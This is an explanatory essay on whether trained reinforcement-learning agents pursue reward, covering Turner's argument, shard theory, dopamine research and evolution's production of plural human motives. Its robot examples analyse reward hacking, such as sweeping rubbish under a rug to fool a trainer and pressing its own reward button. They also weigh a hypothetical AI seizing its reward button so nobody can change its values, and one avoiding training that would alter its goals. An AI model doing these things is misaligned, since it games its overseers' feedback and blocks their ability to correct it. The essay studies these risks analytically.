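A better version of the argument is based on whether representing reward would help the robot during training. The robot has to tell rubbish from furniture and bins from buckets to tidy well, so training puts pressure on it to represent these. If every piece of rubbish in a bin earns +1 and nothing else does, a robot that also represents the +1 does no better than one that doesn't. Training would then put no pressure on the robot either towards or against thinking about reward. This conclusion depends on the robot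 always getting +1 for putting rubbish in a bin and never for anything else.

Turner addresses why a robot early in training wouldn't think "if I put the rubbish away, I'll get reward" and have training reinforce that thought. He answers that if the robot works in a blue room, one could equally ask why it wouldn't think "if I put the rubbish away, the wall will be blue". Both thoughts go along with success, so there is no reason to single out either one. This is a fair reply for a robot that starts from random weights, and it understates his case, since the robot can see the wall but usually can't observe the reward. The comparison gets weaker over a longer training run, because a trainer can move the robot to a room with green walls, but reward goes along with success in every room. The reply is also much weaker for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning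 begins.

The other difficulty is that Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices, so an agent can be one without representing reward at all. A robot that presses its button out of habit, without thinking about reward, could still meet the definition. Showing that the robot won't think about reward therefore doesn't by itself show that it won't be a reward optimizer.

The definition also fits people less well than the essay's main text suggests. In a footnote, Turner says most people offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza would choose the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He takes this as a sign that people have a weak motive to seek pleasant experience. He doesn't know how pleasure is related to the brain's reward signals, and doesn't think they are the same. But if they are close, then most people are reward optimizers when choosing pizza,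 even if they don't optimize for reward when it comes to their children.

### Would the robot press its own button?

Turner also considers what happens if the robot understands what the button does and the trainer leaves it within reach. The robot might reason that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again, until it gradually became a robot that presses buttons and left the rooms dirty. Since it now wants clean rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks most goals would give an agent the same reason, and that this is why people usually don't *wirehead*, or stimulate their own reward system directly. Someone who cares about their dog can foresee that after a year of heroin they might neglect the dog.

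Under Turner's account, a clever robot is less likely to press the button than a stupid one, because only the clever one can see what pressing would do to it. This reverses the usual worry that a cleverer agent is more likely to grab the button. The robot might still take the button away from its trainer. Quintin Pope, a researcher whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, says an AI would probably want to control the button so that nobody could change its values in a way it didn't endorse.

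The robot can refuse to press the button only if it already wants something other than reward, understands how training changes it, and acts on that understanding. A robot that acts only from trained preferences meets neither of the last two conditions, so if it presses the button by accident, the formula applies as usual. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of pressing the button on each encounter, and that a press earns 1 and passing by earns 0. At a step size of 1, the first press raises the chance to about 7%, the second to 32%, and the third to 65%, which makes pressing more likely than passing by.

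Turner's answer to this case is that the trainer should keep the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from their children until they can understand addiction. This is sensible, but Turner thereby concedes that reinforcement can produce a button-presser when the button is available early, so the order in which an agent learns things matters a great deal.

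The same reasoning would also protect a desire for reward. A robot that already wanted the +1s, and foresaw that more training would make it care about clean rooms instead, would have a reason to avoid that training. The argument therefore favours whichever goals form first. Turner expects an agent to adopt a goal that went along with reward, such as putting away rubbish, before it could adopt reward itself as a goal, though he describes this as his current model and holds it weakly. If he is right, foresight would help preserve the values formed in early training, whether there are several or only one.

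### Selecting for reward and for whatever goes with it

Selecting for something does not always produce an agent that pursues it. A common objection, which leaves out the details of how updates work, is that training favours agents that get a lot of reward and so will produce agents that want reward. Turner agrees that training implicitly selects for high reward. His first reply is that the same reasoning would imply that people aim above all to maximise their inclusive fitness, and they don't.

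Human evolution is a counterexample to the rule that selection for X always produces agents that pursue X, but it is much weaker evidence about how often selection has that result. If selection usually produced such agents and evolution were an exception, there would still be good reason to expect reward optimizers. How much weight the human case should carry depends on how closely training resembles evolution.

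His other reply doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its surroundings. Selecting for reward then also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. In the same way, the tidying robot's clean floors, full bins, button presses and +1s all occur together, so selection favours a robot that wants the +1 no more than one that wants any of the others.

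The reply is correct as long as reward and the things that accompany it always come together. But it also gives no advantage to a robot that wants clean floors over one that wants reward, or to a robot that wants four of these things over one that wants only one. Something other than reward must determine which goals the robot ends up with, such as which goals are easiest for the network to learn or which concepts it already has. The reply removes a reason to expect a single desire for reward, but it gives no reason to expect plural values.

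In practice, the behaviour that earns reward sometimes differs from the intended task. Suppose the trainer judges from the doorway and presses the button whenever a floor looks clean. Tidying a room properly takes ten minutes, but one room in ten has a rug, and sweeping the rubbish under it takes five. Over ten rooms, a robot that wants the +1s needs 95 minutes, while a robot that wants clean floors needs 100. The first robot earns about 5% more reward per hour, so selection now slightly favours it.

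Selection also favours other robots. A robot that wants floors to *look* clean will also use the rug. If the trainer then makes other mistakes, such as pressing the button after a polite beep, that motive will no longer be the best one either. Each kind of mistake rules out some of the goals that used to go along with reward, and the remaining goals are closer to wanting the button pressed. No mistake rules out a desire for reward itself, because that desire always goes along with reward. This is a serious argument for expecting reward-seeking, and Turner's reply about red objects doesn't answer it, since the reply assumes that there are no such mistakes.

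The argument establishes which robot would earn the most reward. Training still has to produce that robot through small changes based on what the robot actually does, so a robot that never tries the rug never gets a reward for using it.

### Convergence theorems and what they require

There is mathematics that seems to promise that training will get there. *Convergence theorems* give conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to end up with an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible return. Turner illustrates them with *value iteration*, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly improves each entry by the rule

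V(s) ← the largest, over all actions a, of [r + γV(s′)]

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to. Each round of updates passes information about rewards back by one step.

Suppose the tidying robot can earn +1 on every step forever by picking up rubbish. With a discount rate of 0.9, this is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A panel in the basement pays 100 once, after which the robot earns nothing more. The robot could reach the panel on its eleventh step, so the panel is now worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. After eleven rounds of value iteration, the table contains this number and the robot heads for the basement. It does this without ever having been there, because value iteration uses a complete model of the building.

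Turner compares the robot and its reward button to a person and cocaine. People's learning algorithms obviously don't force them to cross the world to take drugs, however little they liked the idea beforehand, as they could if the theorems applied to people. Turner explains that a learner without a complete model has to find out what actions do by trying them, and the theorems' guarantees hold only if it tries every action. A real agent that did this would soon kill itself. Real agents therefore won't explore that way, and won't try pressing the reward button merely because a theorem requires it. He concludes that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit".

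The formula for policy gradients supports him on exploration. The average change in the robot's preference for pressing the button is

p × (1 − p) × (reward for pressing − reward for not pressing)

where p is now the chance that it presses. Suppose pressing would earn 100, not pressing earns 0, and p is one in a million. The average change is about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller than the 0.25 for picking up rubbish in the kitchen. If p is exactly zero, the average change is zero, whatever the button would pay. An enormous reward that the robot never collects has no effect on it.

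This protection is fragile, because the average is tiny only because presses are so rare. If the robot pressed the button once, at a step size of 1, its preference for pressing would jump by almost 100 and it would press practically every time after that. Smaller steps would make the jump smaller, but an average still hides rare events with large effects. Cocaine addiction is similar in that many people never try the drug, but some who do become addicted.

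Turner's point about death also applies better to a person or a single robot than to the usual training set-up. A trainer using a simulation can restart it after every fatal mistake and run thousands of copies at once. This still comes nowhere near trying everything in a complicated world, but a simulated robot could try many strange things that a careful robot in a real building would avoid.

Convergence also would not settle what the agent wants. If the robot's training world contains no button it can reach, an optimal policy there is to tidy as efficiently as possible, whichever of several goals the robot has. Convergence would show that the robot tidies very well, but not why it tidies or what it would do if it could reach the button.

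### Whose target is it?

Part of the dispute over the essay comes from its title, which suggests that there is only one optimization target. Reward is the target of REINFORCE, but it needn't be the target of the policy that REINFORCE produces. A person who says that reinforcement learning agents maximise reward may therefore be making a correct claim about the algorithm, which Turner takes as a mistaken claim about the policy.

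It can be hard to tell whether a claim about maximising reward describes the training set-up or the trained policy. In a later review of his essay, Turner describes a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, which he understood to claim that reinforcement learning agents will maximise reward. Bengio was surprised when Turner disagreed. A reader suggested that Bengio had only meant that the training set-up looks for a policy with the highest reward, which is true. Turner replied that he was fairly sure Bengio had been talking about how trained policies would behave outside the situations they had trained in. If so, the two did disagree, because an algorithm's success in training doesn't by itself determine what a policy does elsewhere.

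Even for the policy alone, "maximising reward" can mean several things. The tidying robot might try to get the trainer to press the button, press it itself, change the number in the computer's memory, or get the trainer's approval. The button press, the number and the approval normally occur together until somebody tampers with one of them. Olli Järviniemi, who also reviewed the essay, complains that people often take reward maximisation for granted without saying which of these they mean. He agrees with Turner that it isn't true by definition that a trained agent will pursue reward. But he thinks various kinds of reward-seeking are very likely, and regrets that readers could have taken his praise for the essay to mean the opposite.

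Both of Turner's opinions are consistent with the formula. He accepts that an agent can have reward as its goal because its designers built it to plan for reward, as with AIXI, an idealised planner that maximises reward. For an agent that learns by policy gradients, wanting reward is one of many possible results of training. Which result is most likely depends on how often reward differs from success at the task, what the agent tries, and what it could already represent when training began.

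The update formula explains how a single reward signal can make different actions more likely in different situations. This doesn't show that the agent has plural values, because those probabilities could come from habits as easily as from desires.

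## How reinforcement could build values tied to situations, and what the brain shows

In September 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, an account of how people's habits turn into values. In this theory, a child starts with simple reactions that reward has strengthened. As she learns to predict and plan, some of these reactions grow into desires for particular things in the world, each strongest in situations like the ones where it formed.

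### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that learning sets most of the brain's detailed wiring. Genes determine the large-scale layout, such as which regions connect to which, but connections within small patches of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) start out largely random. They also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will see, hear and think next, and corrects itself when it is wrong. A child builds a model of the world this way, as a language model learns by predicting text. Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. Genes build a reward system deep in the brain, and reward makes the thoughts and actions that led to it more likely in similar circumstances.

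If the wiring assumption is right, it limits what genes can do directly. They can connect a sugar detector to the reward system because taste buds grow in a predictable place. But they can't easily connect the concept of death to a fear circuit, because people have to learn that concept and it ends up in different neurons in different people. Pope and Turner conclude that genes influence most values indirectly, by determining what is rewarding.

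Pope and Turner define a value very broadly, as an influence on decisions that depends on the context. A *shard* is a set of such influences that grew out of similar rewarding events. The context is the person's mental state, so thinking about a friend can activate a shard even when the friend is away. Under this definition, a baby's reflex of grabbing the juice in front of her is already part of a shard, although she doesn't yet pursue juice for its own sake. In their view, shards share one model of the world, and most have a goal only in the sense that a thermostat does, so they are not like little people inside the head.

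### From a reflex to a desire for juice

Pope and Turner speculate about how a baby comes to want juice. They deliberately keep the case simple by assuming that her genes give her a reward circuit that fires when she tastes sugar while hungry.

At first she gets juice by luck. She reaches for a pouch in front of her and drinks, and the reward strengthens her tendency to reach for pouches she can see. She has no model of the room yet, so she behaves the same way whether or not there is another pouch behind her.

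A few months later she has a rough model of the room, which includes a juice pouch behind her. She happens to turn round, sees the pouch, grabs it by reflex and drinks. The reward strengthens turning round when she thinks there is juice behind her, so a belief now helps trigger the action. As she learns what her movements do, reward also strengthens crude planning, in which she moves because she predicts it will bring juice into view.

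By now other shards have formed too, and one may draw her towards a smiling adult across the room. If she kept turning back and forth, she would get neither the juice nor the smile, so learning favours sticking to one plan. Pope and Turner describe the shards as *bidding* for and against plans. When the juice shard is active, it makes her more likely to choose plans that, according to her model, end with her drinking juice.

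The habit becomes a value mainly through planning, because a child who plans would open a cupboard to get a hidden pouch. Pope and Turner discuss this step only briefly.

Shard theory offers an explanation for why the child wants juice rather than the firing of her sugar circuit. The thoughts that lead her to drink are about the juice pouch, so those thoughts get stronger, while thoughts about reward circuits don't because they played no part in getting the juice. If, as an adult, she could have a wire put into her brain to stimulate the sugar circuit directly, she would correctly predict that she would then drink less juice, so her juice shard would weigh against getting the wire.

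This argument resembles the pizza argument and needs the same correction. The remaining claim is that thinking about her reward circuit wouldn't have brought the baby any extra sugar. That is plausible for a baby, but an adult who buys diet drinks has found a way to get the sweet taste without the sugar. Pope and Turner allow for such cases, since they think people can also form shards that aim at rewarding experiences themselves, and that these partly explain why people seem to value pleasure for its own sake.

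### What the theory explains and what it rules out

The philosopher Peter Singer asks whether you would ruin your shoes to save a child drowning in a pond. Most people would, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner explain the difference by how concern for children might form. Genes may supply a crude circuit that rewards the sight of a smile. When someone helps a lost child find her parents and the child smiles, the reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. Nearly all such events in a person's life happen face to face, so seeing a child in trouble activates the resulting shard much more strongly than knowing that such a child exists somewhere.

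Shard theorists explain *scope insensitivity* in the same way. People will pay more to protect more children, but the amount grows much more slowly than the number, perhaps as a logarithm. Someone might give £10 to protect ten children, £20 to protect a hundred, and £30 to protect a thousand. On this account, people's concern formed in encounters with one child at a time, and nothing in those encounters would have made it grow in proportion to numbers, even though people can multiply. This explains why the amounts don't increase in a straight line, but it doesn't predict any particular curve.

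The theory can also explain why some people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. A shopper with one fixed ranking of sweets, health and time would walk down the aisle and either buy sweets or not. If seeing sweets activates an otherwise inactive shard, the shopper has a reason to take another route. This example supports the idea that values are tied to situations better than the drowning child does, because the shopper acts as though their own preferences will change in the aisle.

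Most of these explanations were devised after the facts were known, and some have gaps. Many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but would take $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365. Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant offers activate different shards, but admit they have no satisfying account of why. They also report a pigeon experiment whose results seem to conflict with their explanation of why people stick with failing plans.

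Shard theory's proponents illustrate what it rules out with an invented claim that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. People have no history of reward for being timid near sunflowers, so the theory predicts no such effect. But a reader reasonably objected that sunflowers resemble other calm, natural places, and that almost any reaction to them could be traced back to rewards in those places. In the example of the robot that learned in a kitchen and a corridor, the effect of a kitchen reward on the corridor depended on how the policy stored its preferences. Until shard theory specifies which situations count as similar for a human brain, it rules out very little.

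The theory also handles some cases badly. A first-time mammal mother starts grooming her young at once, though she has never been rewarded for it. Rats deprived of salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. A defender of the theory conceded that it "loses points" on both if prediction and reinforcement are the only mechanisms. An obvious explanation for the rats is that lacking salt changes which tastes are rewarding, but then the brain's reward depends on the state of the body as well as on what the animal gets.

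### Can a learned value be heritable?

In *The heritability of human values* (October 2022), an evolutionary psychologist argued that shard theory treats the newborn mind as close to a blank slate. *Heritability* is the share of the differences among people in a group that genetic differences account for. The critique cites twin studies that put it at about 40% for political values. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, most of them behavioural, found an average of 49%. The psychologist argues that if values came from each person's history of rewards, heritability should fall with age as experience accumulates. It instead tends to rise for behavioural traits.

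Pope replied that he would have guessed a figure of about 50%, and that his theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism. It is a theory of how genes influence values, which they can do by changing what is rewarding. Suppose two sisters grow up with the same food, but one has a reward circuit that responds twice as strongly to sugar. Even if they learn in the same way, they will probably come to want different foods.

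Steven Byrnes, whose work on learning in the brain influenced the theory, used the same idea to explain the rise with age. A hypothetical Alice has inborn rewards that would make her sympathetic to authoritarian politics, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears an argument for it. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across views that suit her. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what kind of reward could have this effect.

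The critique also objects that genes build hearts and eyes without having to "scan" the finished organ, so they should be able to build values too. Pope answers that the difficulty is in connecting inborn circuits to concepts the brain learns later. A heart grows in a predictable place, but the neurons that come to represent death will differ from person to person. Byrnes points out that some cultures might have two concepts of death, and that small children may have none. Genes might still produce a fear of death indirectly, which he thinks would probably involve learning.

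These replies show that learned values can be heritable, but they make the theory less simple. Pope and Turner called the inborn reward circuitry "crude". Byrnes calls it complex and intricate, and guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. He likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani, and nobody thinks each of these desires has its own gene. If he is right, learning turns a modest number of inborn rewards into a huge number of desires, though thousands of lines of pseudocode could still describe many different rewards.

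### Old ideas and missing mathematics

Another critic accepted that most of shard theory is at least roughly true, but said almost none of the true part was new. Researchers on *predictive processing*, who treat the brain as a machine for predicting its inputs, had already described much of it, as had people who model the mind as a group of interacting agents. The critic thought the new claims, such as the one about what genes can't reach, were mostly confused, and that the new vocabulary made the older work harder to find.

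Shard theory's lack of originality doesn't make it false, and one reader took its resemblance to older work as support. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, different brain regions specialise in tracking prey, sticking to a rock or fleeing a predator. Each sends a bid to the striatum, which lets the strongest one control the muscles. This looks very much like bidding between shards. It is evidence that brains can have several competing motives, but not that the motives come from reward, since the fish may have been born with the specialised regions. To support shard theory, the lamprey would have to acquire a new bidder through reinforcement.

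A more serious problem is that Pope and Turner don't define a shard mathematically or give a rule for counting shards. Readers asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. Another reader compared the theory with AlphaGo, a Go program with a network that estimates how good each position is. Those estimates already depend heavily on context, so the reader asked what shard theory predicts that an ordinary learned value function doesn't.

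A researcher could define shards by rewarding the agent in one situation and measuring how much its behaviour changes in others, as in the kitchen and corridor example. If a kitchen reward had no effect in the corridor, the two rooms would involve separate shards, and if it had the same effect in both, they would involve one. Most real cases would fall in between, so the number of shards would depend on the cutoff the researcher chose. This test would not distinguish habits from desires, which is why the maze experiments on trained networks also measure what the agent does when its goal moves.

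### How many reward signals does a brain have?

The baby in Pope and Turner's story has only one reward circuit, for sugar, but they write that the human reward system offers "a range of feedback signals" and that many shards grow at once. Humans are therefore a doubtful example of plural values arising from a single scalar.

It could still be an example if the brain combined all these signals into one number before learning from them, as a trainer does with a blended reward. Sugar, smiles and a lack of pain would then all raise the same total. Alternatively, different parts of the brain could learn from different signals.

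The best-known evidence for a single number comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings of these neurons in monkeys with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the *reward prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the forecast of return before this moment, and V(s′) is the forecast after it. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. Suppose a squirt of juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey initially expects nothing. When juice arrives without warning, δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned that a light always comes on before the juice, the light raises the forecast from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 when the light comes on. When the juice then arrives as expected,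 δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

The neurons behaved in the same way, firing a burst for unexpected juice. After training, the burst moved to the signal that predicted the juice, and when the expected juice didn't come, firing dropped at the time it should have arrived. Schultz and colleagues also noted that most of the neurons responded alike, and that different kinds of reward had similar effects on them. Dopamine neurons send their output to large areas of the brain. These findings fit a system that broadcasts one number without recording what it was for.

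A single reward number can still depend on what the animal needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of how the body's internal state affects learning, cites a model that explains why dopamine responses to the taste of salt change with the animal's need for it. *Homeostasis* is the process of keeping quantities such as salt, water and temperature near their proper levels. If salty water can be rewarding to a rat one day and unpleasant another, the rat's reward depends partly on a measure of the salt in its body. A brain that works this way would track several needs even if it learned from a single number.

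Later recordings show that dopamine neurons differ more than the early work suggested, but not all the differences are evidence for several kinds of reward. Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) found that some dopamine neurons in mice respond as if the predicted reward were large and others as if it were small, so the same medium-sized drop of juice can be better than predicted for one neuron and worse than predicted for another. Together, these predictions can represent the whole range of likely outcomes, but they are all predictions of the same quantity.

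Ben Engelhard and colleagues (2019) recorded more than 300 dopamine neurons while mice ran through a virtual maze. Different groups of neurons responded to different things, such as what the mouse saw or how it moved, but they also encoded reward. The dopamine signal is therefore richer than a single number. The extra information about where the mouse was and what it was doing could help with credit assignment, but it doesn't have to mean that the mouse has more than one kind of reward.

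William Menegas and colleagues (2018) found stronger evidence in mice. Dopamine signals at the tail of the striatum grew with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but didn't track the value of rewards. Mice without the neurons that carry these signals still backed away from a threatening stimulus at first, but were worse at continuing to avoid it. Mice also avoided an option that triggered artificial stimulation of these neurons. Menegas and colleagues concluded that dopamine supports at least two kinds of learning, one for seeking rewards and one for avoiding threats. If so, a mouse has at least two learning signals, and the threat signal can't simply be a low value of the reward signal.

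### A common currency for choices

Even if a brain learned from several signals, it would still need a way to choose between an apple and a film. According to the review *Representations of Value in the Brain*, economic models of choice assume that the chooser compares options on one scale, called a *common currency*, because choices could otherwise be inconsistent.

In *The Root of All Value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined 13 fMRI studies to look for such a scale. fMRI measures changes in blood flow as a guide to where neurons are active. The region that most consistently tracked how much people valued different rewards was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), behind the forehead near the brain's midline.

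In a well-known experiment by Vikram Chib and colleagues, described in *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, people in a scanner chose among money, trinkets and snacks. Activity in one part of the vmPFC reflected how much a person was willing to pay, whichever kind of good was on offer. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, tested whether the format of an offer matters by having volunteers choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. The front part of the vmPFC tracked value in both cases, and a program trained on brain activity from the seen lotteries could also decode the value of the heard ones.

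Other results suggest something like an exchange rate between different rewards. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, whose subtitle asks whether a common currency exists, describes a study in which activity towards the back of the same region tracked how people traded money for the sight of attractive faces.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, a single point in an fMRI scan covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, so money and snacks could activate the same point through different cells. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* similarly notes that overlapping activity is consistent with a common currency but doesn't prove it. The paper regards studies that predict value in one category from activity patterns in another as stronger evidence, but the two earlier studies of this kind that it discusses used only rewards. Second, larger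 rewards are also more *salient*, meaning that they attract more attention. To separate value from salience, researchers also need bad outcomes, such as a chance of a painful shock, which is highly salient, like a chance of winning £100, but has negative value.

Even if the vmPFC does hold a common currency, a person could compare juice and friendship on one scale and still want both for their own sake, like the robot that ranked situations by 3C + 2B. The person could have learned to want both from one signal or from several. So the research on common currency doesn't count against plural values, and doesn't show that a single reward produced them.

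### One learner against four

Simulations can compare agents that combine their needs before learning with agents that combine them only when they act. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, put simulated agents in a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent could see the squares around it and the levels of its four needs. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5, and dropped by 0.004 per step unless the agent found the matching resource. An agent that stayed next to one resource would satisfy one need while the other three ran down. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps and had to learn as it went.

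One design was a single learner with one reward for all four needs. At each step it received the reduction in its total discomfort D, where

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

and each d is the distance between a need and its target. The other design had four learners in one body. Each received the reduction in its own discomfort, which depended on one need alone and equals d² with the same exponents. All the learners were *Q-learners*, which forecast the return from each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. The four-learner agent added up the four forecasts for each action and usually took the action with the highest total.

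Adding the forecasts allows compromise. Suppose the food learner forecasts 3 for going left, 0 for going right and 2 for going up, while the water learner forecasts 0, 3 and 2. Going up has the highest total, 4, although neither learner would have picked it alone.

Dulberg and colleagues gave the two designs about 1.09 million adjustable parameters each. They also used the discount rate that suited the single learner best for both, so the comparison didn't obviously favour the four learners.

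The single learner reliably brought all its needs close to their targets, but it did better if it explored at random early in its life, and the researchers had to tune how long this lasted. The four-learner agent did as well as or better than the best single learners with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues' explanation is that when one learner determines what the agent does, the others end up in places they wouldn't have gone, so the water learner explores while the food learner exploits what it knows.

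To test how the agents coped with disruption, they then fixed one need at 20 halfway through the run. This was far above anything the agents had experienced, and no action could change it. The four-learner agent kept the other three needs steady, while the single learner lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The reward formulas may explain why. The table compares the reward each design gives for the same improvement in food, ignoring the small drop in needs at each step.

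| Situation | Reward to the single learner | Reward to the food learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four needs are at 0.5, and food rises to 1.5 | 3.35 | 8 |
| The other needs are on target, and food rises from 3 to 4 | 3 | 3 |
| As above, but another need is stuck at 20 | 0.03 | 3 |

Once one need is stuck, the same improvement in food gives the single learner about a ninetieth of the reward it did before, because its total discomfort is so large that food barely changes it. The food learner's reward stays the same because it doesn't depend on the other needs. The single learner's trouble may therefore come from how its reward combines the needs rather than from having only one reward. A plain sum of the four squared distances would also be a single reward, and it would have avoided this effect. The network might still have struggled with a need level it had never seen, although the four-learner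 agent received the same unfamiliar input.

The same group's longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg et al., 2023), used more kinds of environment. The four-learner design again explored without being told to, and it coped better when the environment changed and as the researchers added more needs. They suggest that this may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

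The simulations are good evidence that separate learners can help an animal with many needs, so evolution might have favoured them. They aren't evidence that the human brain has separate learners. They also don't test whether one signal can create many values, because the designers built all four needs into both agents' rewards.

### One signal in many situations, or many signals?

Evidence from the brain favours many learning signals over a single one. Hunger, thirst and the need for salt affect what is rewarding, and in mice at least, threats appear to have their own learning signal. Researchers have not settled whether the brain merges most of the other signals into one number before it learns, and the classic dopamine results are still the best reason to think it does. Even if it does, that number combines many inborn standards, so several of a person's goals could simply copy those standards.

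Learning in different situations also seems to explain how a limited set of inborn rewards leads to so many particular attachments. Byrnes remarks that he would like the Charles River a little more if he had had his first kiss there. Someone with the same reward circuits whose first kiss was at a bus station might feel something for bus stations. The reward is the same, and the situation determines what it attaches to. This is the most convincing part of shard theory, and it doesn't depend on any claim about what genes can access.

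Testing whether one signal is enough to produce plural values would require something like Pope and Turner's baby, whose only reward comes from a sugar circuit. She might come to want juice, the biscuit tin and visits from the grandmother who brings cake. If she lost interest in the visits once she learned there would be no more cake, she would have wanted them only for the sugar. If she still looked forward to them, one signal would have given her a second thing to value for its own sake, at least for a time. Observing real children can't settle this, because a grandmother also smiles, hugs and keeps them warm, and each of these may be rewarding in its own right.

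Nobody can raise a child with a single reward, so human development can show that a few reward signals lead to many values, but not that one signal does. It also does not explain where those signals come from. Babies are born finding sugar and smiles rewarding, although the evolution that produced these rewards selected only for copies of genes.

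## Why selection for fitness gave humans many motives

Babies are born liking sugar because their ancestors who liked it ate more ripe fruit, survived more winters and left more descendants. It is harder to explain why babies aren't born wanting descendants. Natural selection favors a gene only for effects that lead to more copies of it, so a woman who cared only about leaving copies of her genes ought to have left more of them than a woman who also cared about sweets, music and old friends. Yet people do care about these other things.

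### Rewards that arrive in time

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagines a person who wants only inclusive fitness. She would have sex only to conceive, and she would give up sweets as soon as they harmed her chances of having children. Even without an appetite, she would eat, because she would know that starving people have no children. She would explore new places because she knew that ancestors who explored had left more descendants. Her behaviour could be as varied as anyone's even though she had only one value.

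He thinks such a person is possible in principle, but she would need to know a great deal. She would have to understand, for example, why a sister counts as close kin and a chimpanzee doesn't, although by Yudkowsky's figure chimpanzees share 95% of her genes. Kinship in this sense depends on the genes that differ from person to person, and her sister has an even chance of sharing each of those. She would also need to know when returning favours or showing off would increase her fitness. Biologists worked most of this out only recently, and nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

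Animals learned from reward for millions of years before any brain could plan far ahead. An animal that eats sugar in autumn stores it as fat, lives off the fat through winter, mates in spring, and has young in summer. If the young were its only reward, credit assignment would have to spread that reward over everything the animal had done since autumn. A sweet taste arrives within a second of the bite. So genes spread that made sweetness rewarding, along with sex, nest-building, helping siblings and gaining allies. Over many generations, each of these correlated with having descendants, and each reward came soon enough for the animal to learn from it.

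Much later, human ancestors evolved the ability to plan through long chains of consequences, and they used it to get the things that already rewarded them. Yudkowsky calls this a relatively simple addition. An engineer could have thrown out the old rewards and given the new planner the information that fatty food and sex usually increase fitness, but natural selection can't redesign a brain all at once.

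People therefore seek sweetness, sex and music whether or not these lead to children, and they have invented condoms, chocolate and recordings of Bach. In Yudkowsky's phrase, evolution's single aim "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". (Pope and Turner gave "shard" its technical meaning fifteen years later.)

This explanation doesn't make the result inevitable. Yudkowsky attributes it mainly to evolution being a poor designer, and also to early brains being able to use only short-term desires. He allows that another billion years of natural selection might produce true fitness maximizers. If he is right, the human case is a good precedent only for processes that share evolution's weaknesses, and people disagree about whether AI training does.

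### Executing adaptations

The idea behind Yudkowsky's essay comes from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the field's founders, wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection can only make features more or less common over generations, according to their average results. It can't adjust one animal's behaviour to suit a particular situation.

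The wiki illustrates this with taste buds. If they worked to maximise fitness, someone who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. In a companion essay, Yudkowsky says taste buds are adapted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit. They still respond to sugar the same way now that chocolate is cheap.

Explaining how something works doesn't show that it has no goal. A chess computer only executes instructions, and we still say that it tries to win. But descriptions of a thing's mechanism and of its goal lead to different predictions about unfamiliar situations. A chess computer will still search for a win in a position that nobody has ever seen, whereas taste buds in a sweet shop go on responding to sugar even when more of it is bad for their owner's chances of having children.

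People can reason about situations their ancestors never met, but they rarely use this ability to make as many copies of their genes as possible. Plenty of people use contraception because they know how reproduction works, and few men donate as much sperm as clinics will accept. "Fitness-maximizer" therefore describes people badly. "Adaptation-executer" can also mislead if it suggests that people have only fixed responses. People inherit a set of rewards and an ability to learn from them, so they can learn to enjoy Bach recordings without inheriting a specific response to them.

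### Parental care and the case for several ultimate ends

Selection could have given people many rewards but only one ultimate end. A psychological hedonist can accept everything in Yudkowsky's account and add that people want sugar, sex and status only for the pleasure they bring. In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson used the care of children to argue that selection was more likely to have produced several ultimate ends.

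Sober and Wilson compare three kinds of parent. An altruistic parent wants her child to do well for its own sake. A hedonistic parent wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but she feels good when her child is thriving and bad when the child suffers. A pluralistic parent has both kinds of motive. Selection favours one or another depending on whether the necessary mutations occurred, how much energy each design uses, and how reliably each gets the child looked after. Sober and Wilson see no reason why the altruistic parent would be less likely to arise by mutation or would use more energy, so they base their argument on reliability.

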